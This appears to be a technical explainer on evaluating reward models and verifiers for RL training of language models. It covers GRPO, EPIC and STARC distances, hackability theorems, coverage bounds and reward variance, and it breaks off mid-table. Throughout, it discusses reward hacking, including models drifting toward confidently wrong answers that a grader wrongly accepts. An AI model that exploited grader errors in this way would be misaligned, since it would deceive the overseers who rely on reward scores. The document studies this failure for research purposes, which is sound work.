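# Judging Reward Signals by the Model They Train

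## How graders train models and how graders are usually tested

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next in a text. Developers first train it to continue text from the internet and then to imitate good answers to questions. After that, they usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a second language model, or a short program that compares an answer with an answer key.

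Developers usually test a grader once, on a fixed collection of answers that people or other models wrote. If it does well, they may then use it to train any number of different models. This assumes that a grader that is reliable on the collected answers will also be reliable on the answers a model writes during training.

### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, since for each prompt it amounts to a probability distribution over answers. The *initial policy* is the model at the moment reinforcement learning begins, and a *checkpoint* is a saved state from partway through. In each training step the algorithm draws a batch of prompts, samples answers from the policy, collects a score for each answer and nudges the model's parameters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the general shape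 of that nudge, the *policy gradient*. For a whole answer it comes to

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely, and $\Psi$ is a score for how good $y$ was. The update makes $y$ more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula uses only answers that the policy wrote, so a grader could misjudge a whole class of answers without affecting training if the policy never produces them.

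Much recent work computes $\Psi$ by comparing answers to the same prompt. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives answer $i$ the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the grader accepts two answers out of eight, scoring them 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is one reason *reward variance*, the spread of a grader's scores over a given model's likely answers, matters as well as accuracy. The rarer accepted answers are in a group, the larger their advantage. *DeepSeekMath*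 used groups of 64, where a single accepted answer has an advantage of about +7.9, whether or not the grader was right to accept it.

Developers often add a brake. They maximize the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the initial policy:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

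The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers it first gave, where the developers have some idea how the grader behaves. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common in training for reasoning, where many implementations switch it off.

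A grader can also improve answers without changing the model. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring answers.

### Where the scores come from

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) took its standard form with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked other answers, four to nine at a time. The team trained a *reward model* on the rankings. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, and training fits that number so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one a person would prefer:

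$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The reward model then scored the policy's answers to 31,000 prompts with no person involved. In a test with five groups of contractors, reward models predicted the preferences of people whose rankings they had trained on only 72.4% of the time, and those of people in the group left out of training 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

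Some tasks allow a more direct check. *Tulu 3* (2024) coined the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a check that accepts or rejects an answer. The verifier may compare a final number with an answer key, run a program against tests, or check a formal proof. An *AI judge* falls between a reward model and a verifier. It is a language model that assesses another model's answers under written instructions, often with a rubric.

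All of these graders make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in verifiers. A checker that compares strings may reject the correct answer "0.5" because the key has "1/2" (a *false negative*), and a test suite with gaps may pass a broken program (a *false positive*). The score that training maximizes is therefore only a *proxy reward* for the *true reward*, the quality that the designers want. When the proxy reward goes up while the true reward goes down, researchers call this *reward hacking*.

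### The usual test

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer, and people have verified that the chosen one is better. The reward model scores the two answers separately and is correct if the chosen answer scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of items it gets right, so random scoring gets 50%. The core of the benchmark has 2,985 items: 358 on ordinary chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. The best of the more than 80 models in the first round scored 89.0 overall, 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on harder chat.

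A hundred of the benchmark's chat items compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and another 95 compare Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B. Many of the coding items pair a correct program with a version containing a bug. These pairs are a sensible way to test whether a reward model can tell good answers from bad ones at all, but the errors of a model being trained in 2026 may look nothing like Alpaca's. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged this gap and called correlating benchmark scores with usefulness in RLHF a crucial next step.

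Two years later, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) still found that most benchmarks evaluate reward models in isolation from the training they are for. Such benchmarks can miss serious failures in training. *R-Align* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in the same setup with each of two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. The proxy reward climbed steadily in both runs, but the trained model's average performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

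### Why training applies the grader to different answers

A reward model's accuracy depends on the answers it is tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy, for a given distribution over pairs of answers, as the probability that the reward model and the true reward put a pair in the same order. Accuracy on a benchmark's pairs is *static accuracy*, and accuracy on pairs the policy itself wrote is *on-policy accuracy*. Training depends on the latter because the grader then scores only the policy's own output. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark figures may mislead when the two sets of answers differ substantially.

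They can differ from the start, since models have their own habits of phrasing, reasoning and error, and they also drift apart during training. *DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment in which a small model learned from filtered answers, sampled from either the initial policy or the current one. The source made little difference early on, but later the current policy's answers worked clearly better, which the paper attributes to the growing distance between the two policies. For the same reason, it warns that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and it tries retraining the reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% of older data. The InstructGPT team had also collected some comparisons of answers from policies already being trained with reinforcement learning, though most of its comparisons came from earlier models.

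### Two graders and two models

An invented example shows how much the mix of answers can matter. To keep the arithmetic simple, the graders accept or reject single answers, as a verifier does. Answers come in three kinds: correct, plainly wrong, and wrong but confidently written. Grader 1 judges the first two kinds perfectly but accepts every confident wrong answer. Grader 2 misjudges 10% of answers at random, whatever their kind.

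| Source of answers | Correct | Plain wrong | Confident wrong | Accuracy of grader 1 | Accuracy of grader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 50% | 48% | 2% | 98% | 90% |
| Model A | 60% | 39% | 1% | 99% | 90% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 90% |

Anyone choosing by the benchmark would pick grader 1, which is the right choice for model A but a bad one for model B. Out of 100 answers from model B, grader 1 accepts 70, of which 40 are wrong. Grader 2 would accept about 34, of which 7 are wrong.

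The table follows from a weighted average. If $p(k)$ is the share of a model's answers that belong to kind $k$, and $a(k)$ is the grader's accuracy on that kind, then

$$\text{accuracy on the model} = \sum_k p(k)\, a(k)$$

Grader 2 has the same $a(k)$ everywhere, so its accuracy doesn't change when the model does. Grader 1's accuracy is 100% minus the share of confident wrong answers, so it becomes the less accurate grader when that share passes 10%. On a benchmark of 1,000 answers, grader 1 would have failed on all 20 of the confident wrong ones. Reporting accuracy by kind of answer would have shown this, but the overall average hid it because such answers were rare in the benchmark. A breakdown helps only if the testers thought of the right kinds and the benchmark includes them.

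For model B with grader 1 and large groups, the GRPO formula gives correct answers and confident wrong answers the same advantage, about +0.65, and gives plain wrong answers about −1.53. Training therefore reduces plain wrong answers but doesn't favor correct answers over confident wrong ones. If the ratio between those two stayed the same, model B would end up 43% correct and 57% confidently wrong, and grader 1 would accept every answer. With grader 2, correct answers average about +1.18 and wrong ones about −0.51, so the training signal still favors correct answers, though random errors weaken it. Grader 1's mistake is an *exploitable error*, a false positive that the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

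### Three claims that are easy to run together

The example illustrates that both a grader's accuracy and the ranking of graders vary with the model. Readers might also conclude that developers should approve graders separately for each model, but the example doesn't establish this.

A grader's accuracy will vary between models whenever it does worse on some kinds of answers than on others and the models differ in how often they give them. How large this effect is in practice is an open question. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier, working without reference answers, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They add that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much these error rates understate the false positives a model can exploit.

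If a strong model's mistakes are harder for every grader to spot, and all the graders lose accuracy at a similar rate, the benchmark overstates their accuracy but its top-ranked grader is still the one to use. The ranking changes only when graders have different weaknesses and some model's answers often fall where the top-ranked grader is weak. Razin and colleagues prove a result of this type for the speed of learning. Because of differences in reward variance, one reward model can train one initial policy faster, while a different reward model is faster for another policy. The collapse in *R-Align* is weaker evidence that rankings can change, because it involved a single policy. It shows that benchmark accuracy missed something important about the two judges, but leaves open whether another policy would have reversed their order.

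*Per-policy certification*, the proposed practice of approving a grader for one named model under stated conditions, could be a bad idea even if rankings do change. The changes might be too small to affect the trained model. Testing on each model's answers might require more trustworthy labels than developers can afford, or a cheaper safeguard, such as retraining the grader on fresh samples, might deal with the same problem. The model also changes during training. Grader 1 is 99% accurate on model A at the start, but it rewards model A's few confident wrong answers exactly as it rewards the correct ones. If training makes those wrong answers more common, the 99% figure no longer applies. A developer relying on that figure would have to repeat the test at later checkpoints and pay for new labels each time.

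## Measures of reward quality that leave the model out

If a grader's accuracy depends on who wrote the answers, one way to avoid the problem is to compare the proxy reward with the true reward directly, without sampling from a model. This is possible when both functions are available, because a reward function assigns a number to every possible behavior. Researchers who train agents for games and simulated robots have developed this idea in the most detail.

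They describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. An agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is the total discounted reward it receives on average. A language model that answers one prompt is the single-step case, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

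The older approach was to train a policy on the learned reward and watch how it behaves. This requires a training run for every reward function, and it can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but puts C ahead of B. The trained agent goes to A and looks fine. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

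### EPIC

Two reward functions can assign different rewards everywhere and still lead to the same behavior. Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Over a whole run, these extra terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, which no action can change. For a language model answering one prompt, shaping adds the same constant to every answer's score.

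*Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, is the distance that Gleave and colleagues designed to ignore both kinds of difference. The first step puts each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and moving to a random state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random starting states. The tester picks the distributions of the random states and actions. Any shaping term cancels out. In the one-step case, $\gamma$ is 0 and the formula reduces to an answer's score minus the average score for that prompt.

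The second step draws transitions from a *coverage distribution* $\mathcal{D}$, computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized rewards, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

A small distance limits *regret*, the true reward lost by optimizing the wrong function. Let $\pi_A^*$ be an optimal policy for the true reward $R_A$, and $\pi_B^*$ an optimal policy for the proxy $R_B$. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a number $K$ such that neither policy, at any time step, makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as $\mathcal{D}$ does. Then

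$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

The theorem still depends on the policies through $K$. If $\mathcal{D}$ never includes a transition that one of the two policies makes, no finite $K$ exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. A uniform $\mathcal{D}$ avoids this, since $K$ is then at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, though, that limit is 10 million, so the distance would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

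Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function, Mirage, to make their own measure fail. In their maze, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured distances using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward function | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of a policy trained on it |
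|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A tester using random or expert transitions would choose Mirage over the reward learned from preferences, and the policy trained on Mirage would do far worse. Only the mixture includes transitions both past the wall and far enough away to reach the remote spot. Mirage is a deliberate worst case, though, and the four learned reward functions in the same experiment ranked in the same order under all three distributions.

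Two of those four came from *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which trains a reward function and a policy together. These policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished reward functions got −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward functions were reasonable on the transitions the first policies made but failed on the different transitions the new policies made. The comparison is imperfect because the first policies had trained on a reward that kept changing, but it is an early example of a reward function working well for one policy and badly for another.

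EPIC's first step draws states independently, so it needs rewards for transitions that the environment doesn't allow. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proved a stronger bound that contains no coverage ratio. STARC, short for *Standardised Reward Comparison*, is a family of distances with three steps. The first removes potential shaping and one further harmless difference: moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. (A coin flip that pays 2 or nothing is worth the same as a certain 1.) One formula that does this is

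$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ is the state that the environment actually produces after action $a$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that some fixed policy collects from state $s$ onward. Any fixed policy will do, including one that acts at random. The second step divides the result by its size, so that scale drops out, and the third measures the distance between the two standardized functions.

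Take any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and suppose the proxy $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then the true reward lost by moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

with a constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the reward functions. There is a matching lower bound: for any two reward functions, some pair of policies loses at least a fixed fraction of the same quantity. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable, and one fixed environment. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so there is little room for a better one. Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. There the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the corresponding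 STARC distance.

STARC leaves the model out because its guarantee covers every policy at once. For language models, this is too demanding. Suppose that, on one prompt, a verifier makes a single mistake among all possible texts. If it accepts one wrong answer, a policy that always writes that answer gets the top score but no true reward. If it rejects one correct answer, a policy that always writes that answer scores no higher than one that always writes nonsense. Either way, the worst-case regret is the full range of the true reward. This is true of both graders in the opening example, and of a verifier whose only mistake is on a string that no model will ever write. Worst-case regret over all policies can therefore separate perfect verifiers from imperfect ones, but it can't rank the imperfect ones.

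In large environments testers also have to estimate STARC from sampled transitions, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly poor estimates for a simulated running robot. The estimated distance was 0.67 for a shaped copy of the true reward, but only 0.25 for a reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal.

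EPIC and STARC also need the true reward, which developers rarely have. Wang and colleagues replace it with pairs of good and bad runs. They train a policy to imitate the bad runs, improve it step by step toward the good ones, and check whether the candidate reward function ranks the resulting policies in order of improvement. In their gridworld, the true reward and its shaped copy both scored 0.98, while a reward with a small bonus for a second goal scored 0.64 and one with a large bonus scored 0.48. The method assumes that the good runs come from an optimal policy, and Wang and colleagues add that a high score validates a reward only in situations that the supplied runs cover.

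### Hackability depends on which policies are possible

An earlier paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), treats whether a change of policy can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward as a yes-or-no question. It defines two reward functions as *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite order.

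Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random, because the set of possible policies is larger. For example, one policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9.

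The main theorem generalizes this. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state is reachable. If the set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning some policy along with every small variation of it, then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets contain open sets too.

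The result is more favorable for a finite set of policies, such as the saved checkpoints of a training run. For any true reward, there is an imperfect but informative proxy that is unhackable on that set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that the original proof used without stating it. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and these points must not all lie on a single line. If they do, two reward functions that aren't flat must either agree about every pair of policies or disagree about every pair. The theorem also shows only that such a proxy exists, not that a developer's own proxy is one.

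A language model fits neither case neatly. Its network has billions of adjustable numbers, far fewer than the number of possible thousand-word answers, so the set of distributions it can represent contains no open subset of policy space. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets of this sort that allow an unhackable proxy and others that don't. In principle, the same grader could therefore be hackable for one network and unhackable for another.

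Later papers use different sets of policies to suit their purposes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rules out hackability on only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the current proxy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use the policies that a training run passes through.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, since training may never find the policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. They suggest that future work weight each such disagreement by the probability that training encounters it, which would require knowing something about the policy and how it learns.

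### Low error with high regret

Average error on a test set is a weaker guide than either distance. Suppose a verifier is wrong about only one kind of bad answer, which makes up 0.1% of the test set. Its accuracy is 99.9%, yet a policy that writes only such answers gets a perfect proxy reward and no true reward. This gap is called the *error-regret mismatch*. Testing more answers from the same source wouldn't close it, because the 99.9% is already correct for that source.

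Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, respond by defining a good proxy relative to a policy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective under some familiar pattern of behavior, the *base policy*. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ on the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed blocks the highway on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway move freely and the rest wait indefinitely.

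By this definition, a grader's quality depends on which answers it grades. In the opening example, grader 1's correlation with correctness is 0.96 on the benchmark answers and 0.43 on model B's answers, while grader 2's correlations are 0.80 and 0.77.

The accompanying theorem limits how much true reward a new policy $\pi$ can lose. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be the gains in true and proxy reward from replacing the base policy with $\pi$, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Write $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ for how often the two policies visit each state and action. If $\pi$ never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy, then

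$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The term $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$ over the new policy's actions, minus 1. Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and these actions are on average five times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy. Then $\chi^2$ is 4, the square root is about 0.87, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward has risen by more than 0.87 standard deviations.

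Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on hackable proxy rewards in five environments. When they did not penalize moving away from the base policy, the true reward collapsed in all five. In the language-model experiment, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37 and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. Penalties prevented the collapse but improved only slightly on the base policy, with scores of 16.81 for the best setting of the usual KL penalty and 16.94 for a $\chi^2$ penalty.

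### The coverage bound

EPIC's $K$ and the $\chi^2$ term both compare how often a policy does something with how often the test data or base policy does it. A short derivation shows why this ratio keeps turning up. Let $q(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the test set, $p(y)$ its probability under the model, and $e(y)$ the grader's error on it, 1 if the grader is wrong and 0 if it is right. Provided that $q(y)$ is above zero for every answer the model can give,

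$$\sum_y p(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, q(y)\,e(y) \le \left(\max_y \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)\sum_y q(y)\,e(y)$$

The error on the model's answers is at most the test error times the largest ratio, over all answers, of the answer's probability under the model to its probability under the test. If the model can give an answer that the test could never include, this ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

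The same argument works for kinds of answer if, within each kind, the grader is as accurate on the model's answers as on the test's. In the opening example, confident wrong answers make up 2% of the benchmark and 40% of model B's output, a ratio of 20. Grader 1's test error is 2%, so the bound on its error for model B is 40%. Its actual error is also 40%, because all its mistakes are on confident wrong answers, the kind with the largest ratio. For model A, the largest ratio is 1.2, so the bound is 2.4%, and the actual error is 1%.

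The bound is a poor way to choose between graders. Grader 2's test error of 10% gives a bound of 200% on model B, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. Grader 2's actual error on model B is still 10%. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which every mistake falls where the model departs most from the test, while grader 2's mistakes are spread evenly.

In theoretical work on learning from fixed data, the same quantity is called the *coverage coefficient*. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives two regret bounds for learned rewards. The bound for picking the highest-scoring answers depends on coverage of all the policies the method might choose. A method that marks down uncertain answers needs good coverage of only the best policy, but it is harder to implement. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a guarantee for best-of-N sampling that applies once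 N is large enough. The required N grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient of the policy the sampling is meant to match.

### Why the ratio explodes for long texts

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, the word or word fragment it adds at each step, so the ratio between two models' probabilities is also a product. If a model gives each token of some answer a probability 1% higher than the test's source does, the ratio over 1,000 tokens is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If the difference is 10% per token, the ratio is about $10^{41}$. Two models that are almost alike token by token can therefore differ so much on whole answers that no achievable test error would give a useful bound.

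In theory, the KL penalty limits the ratio. Suppose the test answers come from the reference model, scores lie between 0 and 1, and training reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective. That optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the ratio can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, however long the answer is. With $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is about 22,000, which is so high that even a test error of 0.1% guarantees nothing. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) derives a bound with the same exponential form for the coverage between two policies trained on different rewards. Much training for reasoning omits the penalty, so this limit doesn't apply there.

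Graders do better in practice than these figures suggest, because their errors are rarely confined to one exact string. The errors follow features such as length, tone or a type of faulty step, and two models can share features without writing the same text. The test therefore has to cover only the features, which is much less demanding, but the relevant features still depend on the policy. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that if the collected data leave out a feature direction that the optimal policy uses, no strategy for choosing which items to label can recover it.

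## Whether a grader separates the answers a model gives

The bounds above depend on how often a grader is wrong. But a grader can rank every answer correctly and still be nearly useless for training if it gives almost the same score to all the answers a model is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the gap between them.

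### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure these gaps with reward variance. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a grader $r$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two answers sampled independently from the policy. The last expression is half the average squared gap between the two answers' scores. Since the averages are over the policy's answers, an answer it almost never produces hardly counts, whatever its score.

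The gradient of the average score shows why the gaps matter:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Subtracting $\bar r$ doesn't change the result, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between them the same. If all the answers have the same score, every term is zero and the model doesn't change. If the scores differ slightly, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the length of the gradient to the standard deviation of the reward times a factor that doesn't depend on the grader.

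A reward model might score a program 0.10 if it crashes, 0.80 if it runs but fails some cases, and 0.85 if it is correct. These scores put the three kinds of program in the correct order.

| Model | Crashes | Fails some cases | Correct | Average score | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.46 | 0.130 |
| Stronger | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.825 | 0.0006 |

The variance is about 200 times smaller for the stronger model, which no longer writes the crashing programs that the reward model penalizes heavily. A second reward model, which gives scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90, ranks programs in the same order, so no accuracy test could distinguish the two. The second reward model's variance is 0.095 for the weaker model and 0.123 for the stronger one. Judged by variance, the first reward model suits the weaker model slightly better, and the second suits the stronger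 model far better.

### What the theorems prove

Razin and colleagues prove three results about the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the average true reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. All three assume that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, but real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

The first result applies to any language model that writes token by token. If $V$ is the reward variance for the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, then

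$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{C}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the maximum answer length, the KL penalty and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. A small gradient at the start wouldn't prove this alone, since the gradient might grow quickly. The proof shows that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, which prevents such growth. In the programming example, a 200-fold drop in variance makes the minimum training time about six times longer if $C$ stays the same. The formula is only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

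The other two results assume a *tabular policy*, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Reinforcing one answer therefore doesn't make similar answers more likely, though it usually would in a neural network.

With that assumption, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. If the reward model ranks every answer correctly but its scores all lie within a range of width $1/T$, training time grows at least in proportion to $T$. A second reward model gives one excellent answer the top score and puts all the others in the wrong order. With 100 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 2%, yet training reaches the target in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by the initial probability of the excellent answer, provided that the KL penalty is small. That probability is tiny for a long text, so the result shows what is possible in principle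 and does not estimate real training times. The full theorem covers nearly every pair of accuracy values. At almost any accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others.

The last theorem shows that the ranking of graders can reverse between models, even when the models start with the same average true reward. It uses two reward models, each of which gives a score of 1 to a different good answer and −1 to everything else. One family of initial policies writes the first good answer fairly often and the second with a probability of at most $1/T^2$, which is one in a million if $T$ is 1,000. In the other family, these probabilities are swapped. Each family reaches the target in a bounded time when trained with the reward model that favors its more likely answer, but with the other reward model it needs a time that grows at least in proportion to $T$. The construction is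 too extreme to show how often such reversals happen in practice.

### Training one model with different reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and UltraFeedback's, with all preference labels coming from ArmoRM. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but nearly removes the gaps between the answers' rewards on those prompts.

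| Grader | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Static accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, so the experiment first rescaled each grader's scores to a total variance of 1 over all the sampled answers. The variance in the table is therefore the fraction of the total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others whatever the answer, which doesn't help train the model to favor one answer over another. By this measure, only about a quarter of the true reward's variance was useful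 for training.

The table also shows that static accuracy can be misleading. Among the five trained reward models, the most accurate on UltraFeedback's answers was the least accurate on Pythia's. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

The flattened reward would have scored perfectly on an accuracy test, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. This isn't surprising, since it gave almost no feedback on half of the prompts. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the trained reward models and could start to fall. Training with accurate graders also typically reached a given true reward with less movement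 away from the initial policy.

Razin and colleagues then correlated the reward models' properties with the gains after one epoch and repeated the experiment with a smaller model in three variations.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | On-policy accuracy and true gain | Variance plus accuracy and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
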